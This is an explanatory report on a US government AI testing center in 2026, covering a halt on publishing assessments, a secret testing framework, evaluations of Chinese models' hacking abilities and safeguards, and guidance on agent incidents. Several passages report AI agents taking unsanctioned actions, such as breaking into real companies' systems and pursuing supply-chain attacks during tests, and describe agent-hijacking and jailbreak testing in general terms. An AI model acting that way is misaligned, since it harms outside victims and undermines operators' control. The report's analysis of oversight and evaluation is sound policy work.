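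Cairncross led a White House office, and the center belongs to the Commerce Department, so it is unclear why the center had to obey him. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage the center about six months earlier. If the report is right, Cairncross had Lutnick's consent before the halt.

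The halt applied to public reports on the center's reviews of AI models. The Journal's sources expected the center to keep testing models and working with other agencies, and in July two sources familiar with its work told Transformer that it was doing so. The halt doesn't seem to have affected the center's guidance. It is less clear whether the halt ever covered Chinese models, because the center later published results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The White House may have exempted such models from the start or approved those reports one by one.

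The halt was supposed to last while the government carried out the executive order, but that can be read in more than one way. The order's last deadline for the testing process was 1 August, and the White House said it had completed the framework by then. If carrying out the order meant completing the framework, the halt should have ended in August. But the order also requires the agencies to "maintain" the classified tests, and that task has no end date.

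Neither Gizmodo nor Transformer describes a written order. If officials gave the order only orally, the center's staff may have had to guess at its limits, and a later director could have trouble establishing what it covered.

There is no good evidence that anyone lifted the order. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to explain why the center "was blocked from publishing model assessment reports". On 8 November, five months after the Journal's story, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News still described publication as halted.

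In the week the Journal reported the halt, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the public with extra safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control bureau directed the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic took the models offline. Ramkumar said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials feared users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. It was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company to shut off its models as unsafe for the public.

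According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. The center's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. The center's evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. Under the halt, the center could not tell the public what it had found.

### A testing framework that stayed secret

The new testing process did not replace the published assessments. On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". The Next Web reported that the administration would not reveal what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, and had classified both the tests and the threshold that determines which models are covered. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August, companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft went to Washington to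 discuss the proposal.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling". He objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini. The secrecy was harder to defend because OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had then confirmed three break-ins by its own models.

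The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that were still unclear, such as which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the center's British counterpart, which also tests American models before release.

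Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its *Complaint* (2026) treats the framework as rules that the government now uses to govern AI and that the public has a right to read. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the White House argued that parts of the evaluation process needed to remain secret, but the suit sought only unclassified records.

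In mid-September the group narrowed its request to four things:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which companies could join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE
- the names of the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse

On 30 October the government refused all of it, despite having struck an agreement with the group in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. It withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government withheld this document under three exemptions, for classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal documents.

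It also said it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. Some of the framework may well deserve protection, especially anything that reveals the threshold. But the order describes a procedure for companies to ask about a model and hand it over, and it is hard to see how knowing that procedure would help an attacker.

### The argument for secrecy

The administration gave no reasons for the publication halt in its brief statement to the Journal. The concerns about Mythos suggest three possible reasons: published results can guide attackers, reveal the government's test methods, and expose unfixed flaws. All three have some truth to them, but they justify withholding whole assessments only if milder measures, such as leaving out dangerous details, publishing later or releasing a summary, would not be enough.

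If an assessment showed that one model wrote working exploits far more often than its rivals, criminals would know which model to try. But Anthropic had announced in April what Mythos could do, and anyone with access to a model can experiment with it, so a score adds little to what a capable attacker can find out alone. Most of the danger comes from publishing details such as a prompt that defeats the safeguards, a working exploit, or the step in making a weapon where the model gave real help.

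An assessment can omit those details and still warn people. In July the center and the UK AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. The testers reported, in a sentence Khanna quotes, that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". A bank can learn something important about the model from that sentence, which doesn't describe any technique.

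The results published since June also fit this premise badly. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, so an attacker can keep a copy permanently and no developer can repair it. If the main fear were that results would lead attackers to dangerous models, these would be among the riskiest to publish, yet they are the ones that appeared. One could argue that users need a warning most when nobody can fix the model. That is a good reason to publish, and it applies to some degree to American models too.

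Revealing test methods is a more serious concern. A developer that knows the questions can train a model on them, and one that knows the NSA's threshold can adjust a model to score just below it. But the center can publish scores while keeping the questions secret, as it did for PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 in its DeepSeek V4 assessment.

If the NSA released the scores of all the models it had tested and said which were covered, outsiders could estimate the threshold from the scores alone. Delaying publication by a few months would not prevent this if the same test were still in use. The government could instead describe abilities in broad terms, for example that a model can break into a small, poorly defended network without help. Such a summary would protect the test but be much harder for anyone else to verify.

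During a test, a model may discover a flaw in widely used software, or the testers may find a way around the model's safeguards. Publishing either before there is a fix would be reckless. But security researchers have long handled this problem through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately, agree on a period for repairs, often 90 days, and publish afterward. The center had already worked in a similar way with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the order's clearinghouse could do the same for flaws in other software.

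Models like Mythos strain this system because they may find flaws faster than people can repair them. Some old equipment in hospitals and power plants will never get a patch. The government might therefore need to keep particular flaws secret for years, but it could still publish a model's overall results without listing those flaws.

Another argument for secrecy is that developers hand over unreleased models voluntarily and may stop if they expect the models' failures to be reported in the news. The order therefore promises them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. Companies seem to tolerate some disclosure. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that the center found. But the companies could choose what to include in those reports, and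 they may object more strongly to a government report they do not control.

A short pause is easier to justify than an open-ended one. In June the NSA was still deciding what to classify, so the center might have released something the government would later want to keep secret. This reason became much weaker once the framework was complete.

The halt is also broader than any of these arguments justifies. The DeepSeek V4 assessment compared models on mathematics and cost, and none of the three premises is a reason to withhold those results. The White House's own AI Action Plan had directed the center to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points.

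### The argument for publication

Publishing assessments lets people outside the government find mistakes. Because the center published its study of cheating, other evaluators could check their own tests for the same loopholes. Readers can dispute the eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 because the center disclosed its benchmarks and weights. A classified test may have similar faults, but far fewer people could notice them.

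Experts with security clearances can check classified work, and for the most dangerous tests there may be no alternative. But there are few such experts in AI, and those inside the government may be reluctant to tell their superiors that an important test is unsound. Developers see some of their own results and can object, but they have little reason to complain when a test makes their model look safer than it is.

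Public assessments also give everyone the same starting point for comparing models. A buyer who saw only DeepSeek's own figures for V4 would not have known that other tests put it much further behind. In a letter that his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd argued that public findings are valuable to other researchers.

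Private evaluators and the British institute can supply some of this, which weakens the argument a little. Like the center, they depend on companies for access to unreleased models, but developers often give the center models with reduced safeguards, which few private groups get. People may also mistake an official result for a seal of approval. A model that does well in a test of resistance to hijacking may still be unsafe for a child to use. A careful report can explain this, but advertisers may leave the explanation out.

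Public trust matters most when the government acts against a company, as it did in the Fable 5 case. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after the company refused to drop contract limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center noted that the action against Fable 5 raised questions about whether this feud had played a part. Allies of the administration denied that it had, and the public had no test results to judge by. Once Anthropic had strengthened the model, the government could have reported how often testers got past its safeguards and how rival models did in the same test, while withholding the method, which it could not responsibly have published.

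The government can brief members of Congress on results that it keeps from the public, which partly substitutes for publishing them. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, told Axios that the administration needed a process for testing models and communicating the results, on "the classified side or unclassified side". Briefings would let lawmakers ask whether a decision had a technical basis, but they would not help a hospital or a bank choose a model. Lawmakers who learned that a test was badly flawed also could not explain the problem to the outside researchers best able to fix it.

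## What the center published after the order

The center published at least five documents between 9 June 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported the publication halt, and early December. Three of them give test results for named models, though all three models came from Chinese companies. The Associated Press was therefore wrong to write in November, without qualification, that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

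| Date in 2026 | Publication | Type | Model's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| April (date of the tests) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | model assessment | China |
| 17 July | GLM-5.2 | model assessment | China |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Kimi K3's hacking ability, with the UK AI Security Institute | joint exercise | China |
| 17 September | GLM-5.3's hacking ability | model assessment | China |
| 16 October | Practices for incidents with AI agents, with the NSA and CISA | guidance | none |
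| 24 November | Draft on measuring uplift, SP 2400-801 | guidance | none |

The table leaves out announcements of agreements. NIST lists the last five items above the DeepSeek evaluation, and the models' release dates confirm that their assessments came after the halt. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July.

CAISI (2026), as the center was then called, completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The report is dated 8 July on its cover but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day it came out. Officials outside the center could have reviewed the report in those nine days, but there is no evidence that they did.

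NIST's news lists are incomplete, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that the center did not publish something. The center's own list omits its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which it put on a separate page. NIST's broader AI news list omits both GLM assessments.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards. The center downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. As with DeepSeek V4, it then checked its setup against the developer's published results.

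The main scores are below, as percentages. On the three mathematics tests, which the table omits, all four models scored at least 95 percent.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
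| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The center concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In its own tests that July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found that the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched that of closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

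Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. The center disagreed, because it did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose questions are secret. GLM-5.2 came much closer to the American models on SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public and may have been in its training data. The center had found the same pattern with DeepSeek V4.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which was not in the DeepSeek report. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Each vulnerability has 16 possible milestones, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses, and the score is the share of milestones the model reached. A model can therefore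 get a respectable score without taking full control of a target.

The American models ranked differently on the two hacking benchmarks. Mythos Preview was far ahead at writing exploits, while GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the capture-the-flag challenges. A government that wanted a single threshold for dangerous hacking ability would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of task.

GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking better than other open-weight models. The center hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and the publicly known attacks never succeeded. The center's automated attacker needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the American models. The evidence for that comparison is thin, since it covers only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

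The results on safeguards depended on how the testers phrased a request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers added a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which have no stated malicious purpose. Refusing such tasks could also block a company that is checking its own software. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. The center scored those answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so the result does not show how useful the answers would have been.

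These tests measure only what a user can get by prompting the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also alter it to remove its refusals, so the center described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

Five weeks after the reported instruction, the center published hacking scores for American models, including Mythos Preview, which had alarmed officials in April. It had tested versions of these models with system-level safeguards switched off, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests. The center depends on developers for that kind of access. The April DeepSeek report has no ExploitBench scores, so the center probably ran at least some of these tests in the spring or summer.

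The report gives comparison scores for Mythos Preview, but these are much less than an assessment. The center tested the safeguards on the public versions of GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus, but it did not report such a test for Mythos Preview or explain what the model's scores meant for a hospital or a software company. The halt evidently did not cover all scores for American models, but the report includes such scores only to show how far behind a Chinese model was.

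### Kimi K3, with the UK AI Security Institute

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to make its weights available by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' warning before attackers could expect to download the model. Working this quickly narrowed the assessment. Because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, the institutes ran only a selection of hacking tests.

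On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious milestone, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached it in 20 tasks on average.

The other main test was a 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. UK AISI and CAISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

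Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can run the model repeatedly. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own once someone had given it access.

But the simulation is easier than a real attack because nobody is defending the network, the designers deliberately left a route through it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A competent security team might notice a real intruder at an early step, so the simulation may be much more like an attack on a company without one.

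The GLM-5.2 score in this exercise does not match the 21.4 percent the center had published six days earlier for the same benchmark. The gap is larger than expected from chance alone, given the earlier report's standard error of 0.9 points. The center did not explain it, but the two institutes may have used different settings. The gap doesn't change the order of the models, but it is a reason not to read much into differences of two or three points between reports.

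The institutes also based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores came from more kinds of tasks. They acknowledged that this made the estimate less certain and called the whole assessment preliminary. They updated it on 12 August.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That would have put the weights online around 28 August. The center published its assessment about three weeks later, on 17 September, so this time its warning came after people could download the model.

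Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the center had judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, also ran their own tests and found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build a complete exploit without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards.

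Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if its own safeguards look better, so these figures need more independent support than the center's would. The result on safeguards is still plausible, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 readily helped with exploits in government tests. Fasano and colleagues also accepted that defenders can use GLM-5.3 to secure their systems.

Mythos Preview was about four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. If the two models are as similar at writing exploits as Anthropic suggests, withholding the strongest American models gives defenders at most a few months to prepare. In that case, a prompt public warning about a Chinese model is also more valuable, because no American agency can keep attackers from downloading the model.

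The later reports cover fewer subjects than the first. The GLM-5.2 assessment included biology, mathematics, science and agent hijacking, while the reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are about hacking. The Kimi K3 report is narrower partly because the model was difficult to run. The White House also wanted help on the subject of hacking that summer, so the center may have been following the government's priorities.

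### The October practices for incidents with AI agents

The center's next publication, on 16 October, dealt with a different danger, AI agents that do things nobody told them to do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends ten voluntary practices to organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The center wrote it with NSA and CISA, two of the three agencies that had gained the lead on cyber testing in June.

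During the summer, AI agents attacked real targets while developers and governments were testing them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic confirmed break-ins by its own models. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the British institute disclosed in August that models from both companies had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during its hacking tests. The institute changed its testing procedures and saw in the incident "a shift in the risk landscape". In October, AISI published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that others will install.

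The introduction to the practices mentions such incidents only in general terms, so the link to these particular cases is an inference from the timing and subject. Work on the problem had also begun before the summer. NIST's cybersecurity program held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants on 14 May, and published the findings on 2 November, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). (The table above leaves out that report because the program did not present it as the center's work.)

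The agencies define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These are the limits the operator sets to keep an agent within its task or under human oversight. They may be implicit, so an agent can cause an incident without breaking a written rule. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

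If a company asks an agent to break into a practice server and the agent goes on to break into another firm's real server, that is a control incident. If the agent attacks the real server because a criminal hid instructions in a web page, it is an ordinary cyberattack carried out through the agent. If an engineer finds and closes an open internet connection on the practice network before any such attack, it is a near-miss. The agencies count near-misses because these can reveal a weak control before anyone gets hurt.

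A control incident does not have to involve hacking. The agencies' other examples include moving physical machinery without authorization, contacting outsiders and making financial transactions. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas it may be the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

The ten practices follow the order in which an organization would deal with an incident:

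| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organization and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors themselves. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyze evidence. 6. Limit the harm and shut down the activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents. |
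| Report | 8. Coordinate with those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

Much of the first stage is standard computer security. An agent should have access only to the tools and data it needs and, where possible, connect only to approved network addresses. Operators should tell it clearly what is out of bounds and be able to stop it quickly. They should also run drills, agree in advance on how to score an incident's severity, and set up a channel for outside victims to report incidents, since a victim may notice a break-in before the company whose agent caused it.

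NIST, NSA and CISA also tell organizations to expect that agents will often "locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" in the environment meant to contain them. They advise limiting communication between agents, so that they cannot coordinate without permission, and watching for ways an agent could copy a model's weights. They warn against using AI systems to test the controls where an action outside the intended scope could harm critical systems.

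The practices apply to developers and evaluators, including the center itself. The center gives hacking tasks to agents that often have weaker safeguards than their public versions. This is the kind of work that went wrong at the British institute.

The weakness of the guidance is that a company can ignore any of it. The agencies cannot use it to make a developer report an incident, and the developer has the most to lose from reporting a serious one. Still, an agreed definition makes it harder for a company to dismiss a break-in as a quirk of a test, and a victim or an insurer can ask whether the company followed the practices. The tenth practice, which recommends that companies disclose publicly, is a little awkward for the center because the White House had restricted the center's own public disclosures four months earlier.

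### The November draft on uplift

On 24 November the center released a draft titled Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift, numbered NIST SP 2400-801. The public can comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The center's earlier guidance had numbers beginning with "NIST AI", so a search for that series could miss the draft.

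A benchmark measures what a model can do alone, while an uplift study measures how much the model helps people. A person may ask the model the wrong question, miss a mistake in its answer, or lack the practical skill to follow its advice. A model could therefore do very well on a biology exam and still give a novice little help in a laboratory. A person can also correct a model's errors, and the two together can do better than either could alone.

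A small invented experiment shows how the measurement works. Suppose researchers randomly divide 100 people into two groups of 50 and ask everyone to find and fix a fault in a computer network. One group may use an AI model and the other may not. If 30 people succeed with the model and 20 without it, then

uplift = 30/50 − 20/50 = 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points.

The random division matters because people who choose to use AI may already be better with computers. But with two groups of this size, the 95 percent margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the true uplift could be anywhere from about 1 point to 39. With 400 people and the same success rates, the margin would shrink to about 10 points. The need for more people is one reason such studies cost much more than a benchmark that a computer can run overnight.

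The result also depends on what the group without AI is allowed to use. If its members can search the internet, the experiment measures what the model adds to a search engine, which is usually more relevant to security. If they have no help, the uplift will probably look larger. Two sound studies of the same model could therefore report different results, and common practices for reporting uplift would make such differences easier to see.

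Dangerous tasks are harder to study. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a real biological weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills, and critics can always dispute how similar the tasks are. Success may also be very rare. If none of 50 novices succeeds with a model's help, the true success rate could still be about 6 percent, which would be alarming if thousands of people tried.

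The center and its British partner published benchmark results for Kimi K3 within a week of its release, but recruiting and testing several hundred people for an uplift study can take months. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Uplift studies are therefore more useful for learning how benchmark scores relate to the help people actually get from a model than for deciding whether to release a particular one.

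The same method can measure benefits. In February 2026 AISI described a pilot study of how much AI models increase workers' productivity. An agency could use a study like that to decide whether to buy an AI system. The center already has a team that studies people using AI at work.

### What stopped

NIST's lists include no assessment devoted to an American frontier model after June. The lists have gaps, so one may exist, but a report by the center on a model like GPT-6 or Mythos 5 would probably have drawn wide attention. The results on American models that the center published after the halt are comparisons in reports on Chinese models.

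The gap in the center's published tests of American models began long before June, however. The center and the British institute published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, both before or close to the public release of the versions tested. The center's later assessments of named models, from DeepSeek in 2025 to GLM-5.3, covered Chinese systems. When the White House stepped in, the center had therefore gone about a year and a half without an assessment like the one on o1.

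This makes the effect of the halt hard to measure. It may have blocked reports that were nearly ready, or it may have ordered what the center was already doing. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models, so it had material to publish, but it is unclear whether it had planned to publish any.

The British institute, also a government tester, works with American companies and still publishes its findings. In the spring it reported on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The center used to publish reports on American models jointly with the institute. The two were still publishing together in July, but on a Chinese model.

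The uplift draft is weak evidence against the Associated Press story, because it came out 16 days later and has no results on any named model. The October practices and the three Chinese assessments are stronger evidence against the story's opening sentence, because they had already appeared when the story ran. The story's narrower statement further down, that the center had stopped issuing public reports on certain AI systems, is accurate if those systems are American.

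The center has listed no assessment of any model, Chinese or American, since 17 September. This gap may mean little, since about five months passed between its evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, when no halt was in force. If the center publishes no report on the next major Chinese model, it will be easier to argue that the halt has widened.

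## Who has run the center

Elizabeth Kelly ran the center for a year, Collin Burns for four days at most, and Chris Fall for three months. Since July 2026, Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been the center's acting director. Judging by public announcements, the center has had no permanent director for more than half the time since Kelly's appointment.

| Dates | Leader | How it ended |
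|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 to 5 February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, director | Kelly left two weeks after Trump took office |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | no announced director | |
| 20 to 23 April 2026 | Collin Burns, chosen as director | the government replaced Burns with Fall |
| 23 April to 20 July 2026 | Chris Fall, director | Fall resigned |
| since July 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting director | |

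### Kelly, and the gap after her

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Kelly as the first director, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. During Kelly's year in charge, the center signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and tested American models jointly with the British institute. Kelly announced her departure on LinkedIn in February 2025, writing that the institute's future was "bright". Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the new administration's plans for the institute were unclear.

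Little public information exists about who led the center for the next 14 months. NIST had no permanent head either. Craig Burkhardt became its acting director in January 2025, according to NIST's *Our Leadership Team*. When NIST presented its AI work in March 2026, the center's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, introduced the center, and the slides named no director. In July, Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, but named only Fall and Burns. The unnamed chief may be Kelly, who had left 17 months earlier, or someone who ran the center without a public announcement.

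### Four days in April

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the center. By 23 April it had chosen Fall instead. The Washington Post and The Daily Signal, both citing unnamed sources, gave different accounts of what happened in between.

According to the Post's unnamed sources, Burns started work on Monday 20 April and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relayed the Post's report that officials were concerned that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. MeriTalk, also citing the Post, wrote that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realized where he had worked.

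According to The Daily Signal's sources, the Commerce Department changed its plan and selected Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and explained only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal first wrote that Burns would leave the center, but later corrected this. Burns had never finished joining, so he could not have been dismissed as director.

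These accounts can be partly reconciled. A new federal employee can start on Monday and still be filling in forms on Thursday, so Burns may have been both at work and in onboarding. The White House may also have made the decision and left the department to carry it out. The accounts still disagree about who decided and why. The department gave no reason for changing its mind, and neither account names the official who made the decision.

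The Post's version is more convincing because it explains the timing. A director from Anthropic would have been awkward for the White House two months after the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk. The Daily Signal's version doesn't explain why an agency would pick a director, begin to bring him in and then reverse the decision within a week. Many outlets later reported that the White House had removed Burns over his ties to Anthropic, but at least some were repeating the Post, so the number of reports adds little to the evidence, which still rests on anonymous sources.

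If the White House learned of Burns's last job only after he had started, either Commerce had not cleared a sensitive appointment with the White House, or someone at the White House had overlooked an obvious item on his résumé. Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the center around the same time, but it is not known whether either was involved in removing Burns.

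There was a reasonable argument against appointing Burns. The center tests models from only a few companies, and its findings can help or hurt each of them. Federal ethics rules generally keep new officials out of particular matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorizes them to take part. Burns would have missed some of the center's most important work if he had to step aside whenever it tested Claude, and taking part would have invited complaints from Anthropic's rivals.

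But the department could have foreseen all of this before it chose Burns, and the Post's sources described concern about the feud with Anthropic, not recusal. The government also treated the company inconsistently. The Daily Signal noted that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview that same month.

The episode probably made the post harder to fill. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them. Anyone at Anthropic now has reason to think the job is closed to them, and candidates from other companies must weigh giving up a well-paid position for one that might end after four days. This is an inference, as no candidate has publicly turned the job down for these reasons.

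### Chris Fall's three months

Unlike Burns, who came from AI research, Fall had spent his career managing government research. He held several posts at the Office of Naval Research, worked on defense programs in the White House science office, and directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, adds that he had spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research, before becoming a senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce. The Commerce Department could appoint him within days because he already worked there.

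Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported Fall's resignation on 20 July, citing two sources. The department confirmed it the same day but gave no reason. A spokesperson for Trump declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026).

The closest thing to an explanation came from a Commerce official, who told Axios that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported, citing the official, that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had been sworn in as head of NIST only 20 days earlier, so if the official is right, the search began about when he arrived, and the department was looking for a successor before anyone outside knew that Fall was leaving.

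In April, the department did not describe Fall's appointment as temporary. Its spokesman called him "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. Agencies sometimes appoint a trusted insider for a few months after a hurried change, and they rarely announce that the appointment is temporary because a caretaker gets little attention. But calling a job temporary is also a convenient way to explain a resignation after the fact. The department could settle the question by releasing the terms of Fall's appointment.

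Several events during Fall's three months could have contributed to his resignation, though none of them shows why he left. The announcement of the center's new agreements disappeared from the department's website, the June executive order gave other agencies the lead in testing models' hacking ability, and the White House reportedly halted the center's model assessments. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) summarizes a CNBC report that the White House had not named the center among the agencies involved in developing GOLD EAGLE, its new clearinghouse for software flaws. Fall may have found the job impossible, or he may have finished the stint he had agreed to.

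Reporters disagreed about how much influence the center had by then. Johnson wrote in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the White House had elevated the center's work as a key way to tell which models were a real leap in capability. CNBC's observation about GOLD EAGLE suggests the center had less influence. Both accounts could be true if officials valued the center's test results but wanted other agencies to make the decisions.

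### Arvind Raman's two jobs

Raman was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he joined NIST. The Senate confirmed him on 18 May 2026 and he was sworn in on 30 June, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). NIST (2026) announced the confirmation on 6 July, and two weeks later he had a second job.

The department's statement on Fall's departure said that Raman would "continue to oversee" the center and also serve as its acting director, which makes him his own supervisor. Normally, a center director who wanted to publish an awkward report would have to persuade the head of NIST, who could also shield the director from pressure from above. With one person in both posts, one fewer official can object to an instruction, but one fewer can delay a report.

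Raman is more senior than Fall was. As head of NIST he is also an under secretary of commerce, so he can deal directly with the secretary and on more equal terms with senior people at other agencies. But he has little time for the center, which is a tiny part of NIST. The agency's responsibilities include five main laboratories and a large share of the government's semiconductor program. Kane or other senior staff probably handle most of the center's daily business, as they seem to have done before Burns arrived.

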